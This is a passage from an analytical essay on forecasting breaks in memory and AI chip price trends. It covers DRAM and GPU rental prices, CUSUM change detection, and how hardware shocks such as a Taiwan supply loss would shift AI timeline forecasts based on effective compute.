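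The smaller increases on longer contracts suggest that the market expected the shortage to ease. Suppose a contract's rent is the average of what both sides expect over its term, and that rents were the same for all terms in May. The 14% rise in the 24-month rent by November then implies a 22% rise for the first year and only a 6% rise for the second. This is a rough estimate, because long contracts usually carry discounts and the chip will be older in the second year.

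Other reports from late November and early December described a weaker market. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply", and its December 3 article *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said some AI startups were quietly trying to offload servers. These reports don't contradict Silicon Data, because rents can fall from week to week and still be well above their level in May. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that in the week to November 28, the rent for the B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour while that for the newer B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85. A few weeks of mixed data aren't enough to show that the shortage is over.

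Switching between measures of GPU rent in 2026 could create an apparent shock or hide a real one. In mid-October, the rent for an H100, an older Nvidia chip, was $2.74 an hour in actual transactions but $3.53 in advertised offers, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). That 29% gap is about as large as the half-year rise in B200 rents.

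### Why a chip series can miss the shock

Epoch AI's sales-weighted series is the best available measure of what AI buyers got for their money, but it would barely show a rise in the price of existing chips. For each quarter, it divides the total peak performance of the chips sold by their total cost. The series uses a single price throughout for every chip except the combined line for Nvidia's H100 and H200, which it prices at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025.

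If the price of a chip rises 30% in a shortage, each dollar buys 23% less performance. But if the series assumes a fixed price, it will show a slight improvement instead, because inflation lowers the real value of a constant dollar price. In the data, for example, the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB200 rises from 1.72 to 1.76 times that of the H100 benchmark between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, although neither its specifications nor its assumed price changed.

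The series can still reflect some effects of a shortage. Its average is weighted by sales, so it falls if buyers can't get the newest chips and settle for older ones. But the series ends in the last quarter of 2025, before most of the rise in memory prices. It also covers only the accelerator card or module, and much of the expensive memory is elsewhere in the server. GamesBeat (2026) reports that HBM was cheaper in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, even as conventional DRAM prices rose sharply. Accurate, up-to-date prices for every AI chip would therefore still have missed most of the shock.

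The memory outside the GPUs in an AI server can cost about as much as a GPU. Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks have 1.5 terabytes (12,000 gigabits) of DRAM for each CPU, according to Le Monde Informatique. At the average DRAM price, that much memory would have cost about $5,500 in the third quarter of 2025 and $23,000 a year later, an increase of more than half the price of an H100.

To detect a shock like this, a forecaster needs the quarterly price of a complete server or the rent for a fixed amount of computing. A chip series with fixed prices better shows whether new designs are still improving. Comparing the two helps separate scarcity from technological progress.

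### How long the shortage might last

Earlier memory booms ended in a bust. A shortage in 1988 eased over the following year. Prices also climbed for about two years from 2016, peaked in 2018, and had fallen by more than half by the end of 2019. These cases suggest that prices can start falling quickly once supply catches up, but two episodes are hardly enough to estimate how long a boom typically lasts. After the 2018 spike reversed, prices did not go back to falling at 0.45 a year.

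This shortage may last longer. Counterpoint expects most major new factories to start production only in 2028, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), and long-term supply agreements will help keep prices high until then. But high prices are already attracting new supply and driving away buyers. The Chinese maker CXMT raised its share of DRAM revenue from 5% to 9% in a year, and PC and phone shipments have fallen about 20%.

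Farmer and Lafond's model, in which a share θ of one year's surprise recurs in the next, gives a forecast that doesn't depend on anyone's view of the market. The surprise in the third quarter of 2026, in natural logs, was 1.41 + 0.45 = 1.86. If θ is 0.63, the expected change over the following year is −0.45 + 0.63 × 1.86 = 0.72, so prices would double again. If θ is 0.25, they would stay roughly flat. TrendForce's forecast of an 8–31% rise for 2027 is between the two but much closer to flat.

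After that year, prices in the model resume their old rate of decline from the new, higher level. That assumption is reasonable when a forecaster knows nothing about the cause of a shock. Here the cause is mostly unusually high profit margins, which give competitors a strong incentive to undercut prices, so it makes sense to expect prices to fall at least part of the way back to the old trend. The spike in memory prices will most likely pass, but possibly not before 2028 or 2029.

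Industry forecasts deserve some caution too. In November, TrendForce (2025) predicted that contract prices for all DRAM would rise 50–55% in the fourth quarter, but revenue rose 29.4%. Quoted contract prices can move well before the average price that buyers pay, because older agreements are still in force.

### How quickly a monitor would notice

A forecaster who tests for a break every time new data arrive will eventually find one by chance. With a fixed 5% cutoff, ten successive looks at a growing series raise the chance of a false alarm to about 19%. Monitoring methods allow for repeated looks. One of the simplest is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which factories have long used to check whether a process has drifted. For each quarter, the forecaster calculates the surprise in standard deviations and updates a running total:

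new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + surprise − 0.5).

Subtracting 0.5 each time keeps ordinary noise from building up. The alarm sounds when the total passes 4. If nothing has changed and the noise is independent, a false alarm occurs about once in 85 years of quarterly data.

The table applies this to DRAM, starting from zero in mid-2025. It is based on TrendForce's revenue figures, including those in Evertiq (2026) and Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026), and on the assumption that shipments grew steadily at 14% a year. The expected quarterly change is a quarter of the annual −0.45. The noise is half the annual 0.385, because variance is proportional to time and standard deviation is the square root of variance.

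| Quarter | Revenue, $ billion | Price change, log units | Surprise | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 41.4 | 0.24 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Q4 2025 | 53.6 | 0.22 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Q1 2026 | 97.0 | 0.56 | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| Q2 2026 | 154.7 | 0.43 | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| Q3 2026 | 192.6 | 0.19 | 1.6 | 9.0 |

The total passes 4 in the first quarter of 2026. TrendForce's figures come out about two months after each quarter ends, so the forecaster would have seen the alarm around the end of May. Someone who read the industry news would have known sooner, since TrendForce reported in November 2025 that suppliers' inventories were almost gone. The alarm is also less reliable than it looks, because the method assumes that each quarter's noise is independent, but a shortage in one quarter tends to continue into the next.

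A change in the long-run rate is much harder to detect. Suppose AI chips normally get cheaper at 0.40 a year, with yearly noise of 0.32. If progress stopped completely, the same monitor would take about four and a half years on average to raise an alarm. If the rate halved to 0.20, it would take about 14 years. Subtracting 0.16 each quarter instead of 0.5 would shorten that delay to about four years, but false alarms would then come every 12 or 13 years. If the noise is a random walk, using weekly or daily prices would not help much, just as adding more machines within a decade would not.

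### Deciding in advance what would count

An alarm doesn't show whether the shock is a passing spike, a level shift or a slope change, and once the data arrive, forecasters can easily argue for the answer they already believe. They can guard against this by writing down the tests, with dates and numbers, before the outcome is known.

The third quarter of 2029 is a reasonable date to judge DRAM prices, since the new factories should have been running for about a year by then. If the price had kept falling at 0.11 a year from its 2025 level, it would be about 30 cents a gigabit. If it falls at that rate from the $1.90 of 2026, it will be about $1.37. The table uses the halfway point on a logarithmic scale, 64 cents, as the dividing line and adds some evidence that doesn't depend on one price.

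| Evidence in late 2029 | Passing spike | Level shift | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average DRAM price per gigabit | Below 64 cents | Above 64 cents, and falling at about 0.11 a year | Above 64 cents, and flat or rising |
| Memory makers' margins | Back to about their level before the shortage | Still unusually high | Ordinary, because production costs have stopped falling |
| Computing per dollar for complete AI servers | Back on the old line | Growing at the old rate from a lower level | Growing more slowly, even with new chips |

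The forecaster should also write down a probability for each outcome and update it when the evidence changes. It is sensible to add an early check, such as whether memory prices fall by more than 25% before the new factories open. If they do, demand must have weakened, and the forecaster would need to revise the outlook for AI spending as well as for prices.

The price test will sometimes give the wrong answer. If the true outcome is a level shift, noise alone would push the 2029 price below 64 cents about one time in eight, and more often if surprises tend to recur. Telling a level shift from a slope change is harder. With three years of prices, the estimated yearly rate would have a standard error of about 0.22, twice the size of the decline the forecaster is looking for. Forecasters will probably be able to tell the two apart from margins and production costs long before they can from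 prices.

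## Carrying the chance of a break into AI timelines

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated capability. Many timeline models estimate that date by working out when developers will have enough effective compute, which Epoch AI defines as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software. If new algorithms let developers reach the same capability with a third of the operations, the same amount of training compute counts as three times as much effective compute.

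Training compute is spending multiplied by operations per dollar, so effective compute is a product of three things, and their log rates add up:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending + growth in price-performance + growth in algorithmic efficiency.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training has been growing 3.5-fold a year, or 1.25 in natural logs, and that the price-performance of AI chips has been growing by 0.40 a year in the same units. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, which adds 1.10. The three rates sum to 2.75 a year, and price-performance accounts for about 15% of that total.

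The algorithmic rate is much less certain than the hardware rate. An earlier Epoch AI timeline model started from a study of computer vision, in which algorithms improved at 0.92 a year, with an 80% interval from 0.56 to 1.78. The width of that interval is three times the hardware rate itself.

Errors in the hardware and algorithmic rates can also cancel. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell for models that anyone can download and run. They divided this by the fall in hardware prices and attributed the remaining gain, about threefold a year, to algorithms. This figure is for running models, not training them. If hardware prices fell more slowly than they assumed, algorithms must have improved faster, and the total is the same. A wrong hardware rate therefore has little effect on a forecast that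 extends both trends, unless one of them breaks.

### Hardware assumptions from 2020 to now

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" was the best-known timeline forecast of the early 2020s. Cotra estimated how many operations it would take to train a transformative AI model, using comparisons such as the computing power of the human brain, and then calculated when someone could afford to run them. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, a log rate of 0.28 per year, and her median date was around 2050. At that rate, a dollar buys about 4,000 times as much computing after thirty years, so the forecast depended heavily on the hardware trend. The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the whole model amounted to an assumption that Moore's law would continue.

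Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the report's inputs with later data from Epoch AI and finds that Cotra was close on both spending and the hardware assumption, operations per dollar. The large error was in algorithms, which Cotra expected to improve by 30% a year but which improved by about 200%. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of that gap, which is 1.09 a year in natural logs. Nostalgebraist had been right that the result depended on one or two rough guesses, but had mentioned the algorithmic one only as an aside.

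Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that the model was overconfident because it gave variables such as the price halving time single fixed values instead of distributions that change over time. This criticism applies directly to breaks. Comparisons between forecasts can involve the same simplification. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* infers one doubling time from forecasters' median hardware prices for 2024 and 2050, then compares it with Cotra's rate for 2025–2100. Two endpoints cannot show whether the forecasters expected the trend to break in between.

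Later models treat hardware in different ways. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the whole economy, hardware efficiency depends on research spending, so a slump in investment would also slow later progress in chips. Epoch AI stresses that the outputs are conditional on the model's assumptions and are not Epoch AI's own predictions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) combines growth in compute with the automation of AI research. Its developers think growth in compute and other inputs could soon slow as companies run into limits on chips, energy and investment. But in most of their simulations, most of the progress comes from software. They do not model AI speeding up hardware research or chip production.

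### What a halt in price-performance would cost

How much a break matters depends on how fast spending and algorithmic efficiency are growing. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase in effective compute, or 6.9 log units, would take. The first row uses current rates. The second assumes spending grows only as fast as the economy, at 0.03 a year, and the third also slows algorithmic progress to a doubling every two years. The last column gives the delay if hardware prices double once and price-performance then grows at its old rate.

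| Spending | Algorithms | Years if price-performance grows at 0.40 | Years if it stops growing | Delay from a one-off doubling of prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.10 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3 months |
| 0.03 | 1.10 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 5 months |
| 0.03 | 0.35 | 8.9 | 18.2 | 11 months |

With spending growing this fast, a complete halt in hardware progress causes a delay of only five months. In the third row, the delay is more than nine years. The delay from a level shift is the natural logarithm of the price rise divided by the total growth rate. The rise in memory prices, about 0.42 in log terms, therefore causes a delay of about eight weeks at current rates.

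Spending can't keep growing 3.5-fold a year for long. In *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov estimated that continuing the trend would require a $140 billion training system in 2028, which he considered borderline plausible, and a $770 billion one in 2030, which he thought would not happen unless AI had crossed enough capability thresholds by then. Once spending stops rising, training compute grows only as fast as price-performance improves, which he put at 1.4-fold a year. Training systems might grow 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and another 2,000-fold increase would then take 22 years. At the rates in the first row, the thousandfold increase would finish in mid-2029, at about the time the limit on spending starts to slow growth.

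The third row is worth including because algorithmic progress may itself depend on compute, since researchers need chips to test ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as limited only by experimental compute. In the long run, algorithms then improve at a fixed multiple of the growth in compute. At today's rates the multiple is about 0.67 (1.10 divided by 1.65), so each 0.1 lost from price-performance growth takes 0.17 off the growth of effective compute. If price-performance stopped improving, the thousandfold increase in the first row would then take 3.3 years instead of 2.9. If spending had levelled off as well, compute would hardly grow, algorithmic progress would stall too, and the increase would take more than a century.

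Whitfill and his co-authors used the model to forecast METR's "time horizon", the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, they found that AI would reach one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay was seven years. These delays come from spending alone, because they assumed that operations per dollar would keep improving at the 2018–2025 rate. A break that slowed this improvement would lengthen the delays.

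Their evidence supports only part of the model. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families of language models, the logarithm of the time horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, over about four orders of magnitude. This tests how compute affects ability when the algorithms stay the same, but not whether slower growth in compute makes algorithms improve more slowly. The assumption also rules out a scenario that Forethought, a research organisation, considers plausible, in which AI automates AI research and software progress keeps accelerating even if hardware stays constant.

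It is also uncertain how quickly algorithmic progress would slow. Whitfill and his co-authors estimate that it moves halfway to its new rate within months. One commenter on Nesov's post guessed, with low confidence, that the rate would take two or three years to halve if companies stopped adding both chips and staff. If the commenter's guess is closer to the truth, a year-long shortage would end before it slowed algorithmic progress much.

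### How far a cost break could move a 2027 forecast

The most prominent recent forecast depends very little on hardware costs. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

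Lifland and colleagues' largest piece of evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese press account. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues concluded that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's contribution.

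To estimate the effect of a cost break, suppose this multiplies the whole current rate of 2.75, giving 4.7 a year. This is only an approximation, because METR measured benchmark scores and not effective compute. If price-performance stopped growing tomorrow, the rate would fall to 4.3, and a milestone one year away would slip by about five weeks. A sudden doubling of hardware prices would delay it by about eight weeks. Both delays are probably overestimates, because a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build and developers will train the models of 2027 largely on hardware they have already installed or ordered. By comparison, the central dates from the forecasters' own methods range from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

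A hardware shock could do more damage if extra compute caused the speed-up. According to 凤凰网, METR looked at compute, hiring, data and algorithms, and judged that changes in the growth of training compute did not explain the speed-up. But outsiders can't check that judgement, because Anthropic redacted the supporting evidence and most of what METR found most informative.

Hardware costs would also matter more if 2027 passed without such an AI. Leaving aside any acceleration from AI itself, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). The chance of a break therefore belongs mainly in the later part of a timeline, after spending has levelled off but before automation has taken over.

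### Adding breaks to the forecast

So far price-performance has either kept its current rate or stopped. A more realistic forecast allows the rate to change at unknown dates. Suppose slope changes arrive at random, λ of them a year on average, and each one raises or lowers the log rate by an amount with mean zero and standard deviation s. A change that arrives u years into a forecast of τ years has τ − u years left to act, so it moves the final log cost by τ − u times its size. Adding up the squared effects over all possible dates gives the extra variance:

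λs² × ∫₀^τ (τ − u)² du = λs²τ³/3.

Ordinary noise grows much more slowly. Its variance is about 1.9K²τ if the forecaster knows the current rate exactly. Here K is the yearly noise, and 1.9 is the multiplier for θ = 0.63 from the hindcasts. The table uses illustrative values of λ = 0.02 (one slope change every 50 years), s = 0.3 and K = 0.3.

| Years ahead | Variance from ordinary noise | Variance from breaks | Standard deviation without breaks | With breaks |
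|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.60 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 17 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 5.1 | 16 | 2.3 | 4.6 |

Breaks add little uncertainty to a five-year forecast, but beyond about 17 years they add more than ordinary noise does. If the forecaster has to estimate the current rate from 36 yearly changes, as for DRAM, the estimation error adds to the ordinary uncertainty, and breaks become the larger source only after about 21 years.

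This helps explain why Farmer and Lafond, who looked no more than 20 years ahead, concluded that breaks do not prevent forecasting. Cotra's calculation relied on a hardware trend for 30 years, and over that period breaks contribute about three times as much variance as noise.

Variance alone gives a poor picture of rare events. With λ at 0.02, there is an 82% chance of no slope change in ten years, and the ordinary range then applies. In the other 18% of cases, a typical change of 0.3 that arrives halfway through would put the final cost out by a factor of 4.5. A simulation handles this better than a formula:

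1. Draw the date of the next slope change from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/λ years, and its size from a distribution with standard deviation s. Repeat until the forecast period ends.
2. Add ordinary noise to each year's change in price-performance.
3. Draw paths for spending and algorithms, and let them respond to hardware costs if the forecaster thinks they would.
4. Add up the three paths and record the date at which effective compute reaches the required level.
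5. Repeat several thousand times. The recorded dates form the timeline.

A quick way to convert uncertainty about cost into uncertainty about dates is to divide the standard deviation of log cost by the growth rate of effective compute. At current rates, the thousandfold increase takes 2.5 years, give or take about three months from hardware noise, and breaks add almost nothing to that uncertainty. In the slowest case, the increase takes 8.9 years, with a standard deviation of 1.6 years from noise alone and 1.8 years with breaks included. Whether spending growth and algorithmic progress slow down matters far more, since it accounts for the difference between 2.5 and 8.9 years.

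### Estimating how often the trend breaks

Computing had only three clear slope changes between 1900 and 2022 from which to estimate λ: an acceleration of about 0.45 in the 1940s, another of 0.53 around 1985 and a slowdown of about 0.24 around 2005. That gives a λ of 0.025 per year, but if breaks arrive at random, the 95% interval runs from 0.005 to 0.072. The root-mean-square size of the three changes is 0.42, which is the right estimate of s when the mean is zero.

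With these values, breaks overtake ordinary noise after about 11 years instead of 17. Changing only λ, to either end of its interval, gives 24 or 6 years.

It is also hard to decide what counts as a break, but this matters less because the formula depends only on the product λs², to which many small changes can contribute as much as a few large ones. A forecaster can take every change of rate in Nordhaus's regression from 1955 to 1995, square them, subtract the squared standard errors (because sampling error alone would produce some apparent changes), and divide the total by the 50 years they cover. The result is 0.0055 a year, close to the 0.0044 from the three clear breaks. However, nearly all of it comes from the 1985 change. The other changes are about as large as sampling error would produce, so the estimate without 1985 is close to zero.

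When one technology's history is this short, evidence from other technologies can help. Over ten years, λ = 0.02 and s = 0.3 add an uncertainty of about 0.08 a year to the average rate. In the DRAM example, the gap between the two values of θ also came to about 0.08 a year, so the illustrative values are reasonable for a typical technology if breaks caused the whole gap. The estimate from computing's own record is about 0.12 a year, and a forecaster could reasonably choose a value between 0.08 and 0.12.

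With the illustrative values, the crossing point moves from 17 years to 15 if the ordinary noise uses the lower θ of 0.25 to avoid counting breaks twice.

The assumption that breaks average zero is also debatable. Two of the three were accelerations, but someone who thinks silicon is near its physical limits would expect the next one to be a slowdown. Giving the size of a break a negative mean expresses that belief better than widening s, which would also make very large accelerations more likely.

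### Which years to use after a break

After a break, old data describe a rate that no longer applies, but the new data are too few to give a precise estimate of the new one. Suppose there are j years of data before the break and k years after it. The variance of the new average is B = 1.9K²/k. The old average is a worse guide to the new rate, with variance A = s² + 1.9K²/j, because the rate has since changed by an unknown amount. The best combination gives the new average a weight of

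A/(A + B).

If K and s are both 0.3 and there are 16 years of old data, the new average gets a weight of 64% after three years and about 85% after ten. Discarding all the data from before the break is therefore too drastic at first, even when the break is certain.

Coyle and Hampton's figures imply that GPU price-performance improved at about 0.27 a year from 2006 to 2022, while Epoch AI's figure since 2023 is 0.40. If the trend broke in 2023, the weighted estimate of the current rate is 0.35. If it didn't, the estimate is the average over all 19 years, 0.29. Using 0.40 instead of 0.29 changes the date of the thousandfold increase by less than six weeks at current rates of spending and algorithmic progress, but by a year and a half in the slowest case.

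The apparent break in 2023 may only reflect a difference in how the two sources measure performance. Epoch AI also compares two chips, Nvidia's P100 from 2016 and its recent GB300, and finds the newer one about 37 times more cost-effective. Over roughly nine years, that is again 0.40 a year. Comparing two chips leaves out everything in between, but the result suggests that a short window isn't the only reason for the higher rate.

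The choice of data can also create a break. Epoch AI once found that the best fit to growth in frontier training compute had a sudden slowdown in about 2018 if the data included two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. With them, estimated recent growth was 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI excluded both as outliers because most of their compute went into simulating games. A forecaster who used only the data since 2018 would have relied on a break that two unusual systems created.

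### Shocks without a precedent

Some shocks are missing from the data because they have never happened. The clearest example is losing Taiwan's chip production to a war, a blockade or an earthquake. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and most of its leading factories are in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that current trends will continue until 2030, but lists supply bottlenecks in chips or energy among the most credible reasons they might not.

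Forecasters can learn almost nothing from the historical record about how likely this is. When an event has not occurred in n years, a common rule puts the 95% upper limit on its yearly probability at about 3/n. The chip industry is roughly 65 years old and has never lost its leading producer, which gives a limit of about 5% a year. But advanced production has been this concentrated for only about a decade, and a decade without a disaster gives a limit of 30%, which is too high to be informative. Forecasters therefore have to base the probability on judgements about geopolitics and geology.

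Price-performance is also the wrong measure for such a shock, because there would be too few chips at any price, and more spending would mostly bid up the price of those that remained. If companies could still buy as many chips as they wanted, but only from the previous generation, the loss would be modest. Epoch AI rates the GB300 at 2.33 times the performance per dollar of an H100, so going back to the H100 would lower performance per dollar by 0.85 log units, or about four months at current rates.

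A breakdown by quantity suits this case better. Another commenter on Nesov's post proposed calculating training compute as

performance per unit of chip area × chip area produced × share of chips used in the training run × training time.

The commenter expected the first three terms to grow by factors of 1.35, 1.65 and 1.5 a year over the next few years. Losing Taiwan would directly reduce the second term, and developers could offset this only by using a larger share of the remaining chips for the largest training runs or by training for longer.

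They would still have the chips they had already bought. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If that growth had been steady, all the chips ever sold would have about as much computing power as 13 months of sales at the current pace. If factories elsewhere could replace a fifth of current supply, the total stock would grow by 18% in the first year instead of the usual 150%.

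The delay to a timeline is roughly

length of the interruption × (1 − growth rate during it / normal growth rate).

If compute stopped growing for three years while algorithmic progress continued at 1.10, the delay would be 3 × (1 − 1.10/2.75), or 1.8 years. If algorithmic progress slowed to 0.35 because researchers were short of chips, the delay would be 2.6 years. Both figures assume that growth resumes at its old rate without catching up to the earlier trend. The three-year pause is only an assumption, but advanced chip factories take years to build and equip.

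It is better to report a possible interruption as a separate scenario than to fold it into λ. If a timeline is already spread over several years, a 10% chance of a two-year delay moves the median by only about two months, which makes a serious disruption look trivial. Two forecasts, one with the interruption and one without, would be more useful for planning. The scenario should also cover what governments would do, because a war could speed computing up as well as slow it down. In the 1940s, military demand may have brought the fast trend forward by several years.

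### Trusting or discounting the long trend

The best argument for trusting the trend is that it has persisted since 1945. In Nordhaus's estimates, the slowest decade still had a rate of 0.22, and the current rate for AI chips is well within the post-war range. Past breaks included both speedups and slowdowns, so forecasters who allow only for slowdowns will tend to underestimate progress.

High profit margins may also allow further price cuts. A commenter on Nesov's post expected unusually fast gains up to 2030 as research spending on AI chips produced results and most of Nvidia's margin disappeared. Nesov put the avoidable margin at no more than 60% of the cost of a complete training system. Cutting the cost by 60% would make computing 2.5 times cheaper, equal to a little over two years of progress at 0.40. But he objected to adding such one-time gains to a forecast, because much of Moore's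 law probably consists of one-time gains. A trend fitted to past data already includes the earlier ones.

One reason to discount the fast trend is that it has been tested so little. It has never gone through a slump as deep as the Depression or the loss of the main chip manufacturer. Since 2005 it has stayed close to its old pace only because of a switch to GPUs, which may have no successor.

Another reason for doubt is that chips have improved during an enormous investment boom. If hardware progress depends on research spending, as it does in *GATE*, price-performance would improve more slowly when AI budgets stopped growing, which is when timelines depend on it most. The three terms in the formula would then not be independent, and slow scenarios would be slower than the table shows. If price-performance growth fell to 0.20 a year in the slowest case, the thousandfold increase would take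 11.9 years instead of 8.9. A forecaster persuaded by this argument should lower the hardware rate only in the scenarios where spending stalls.
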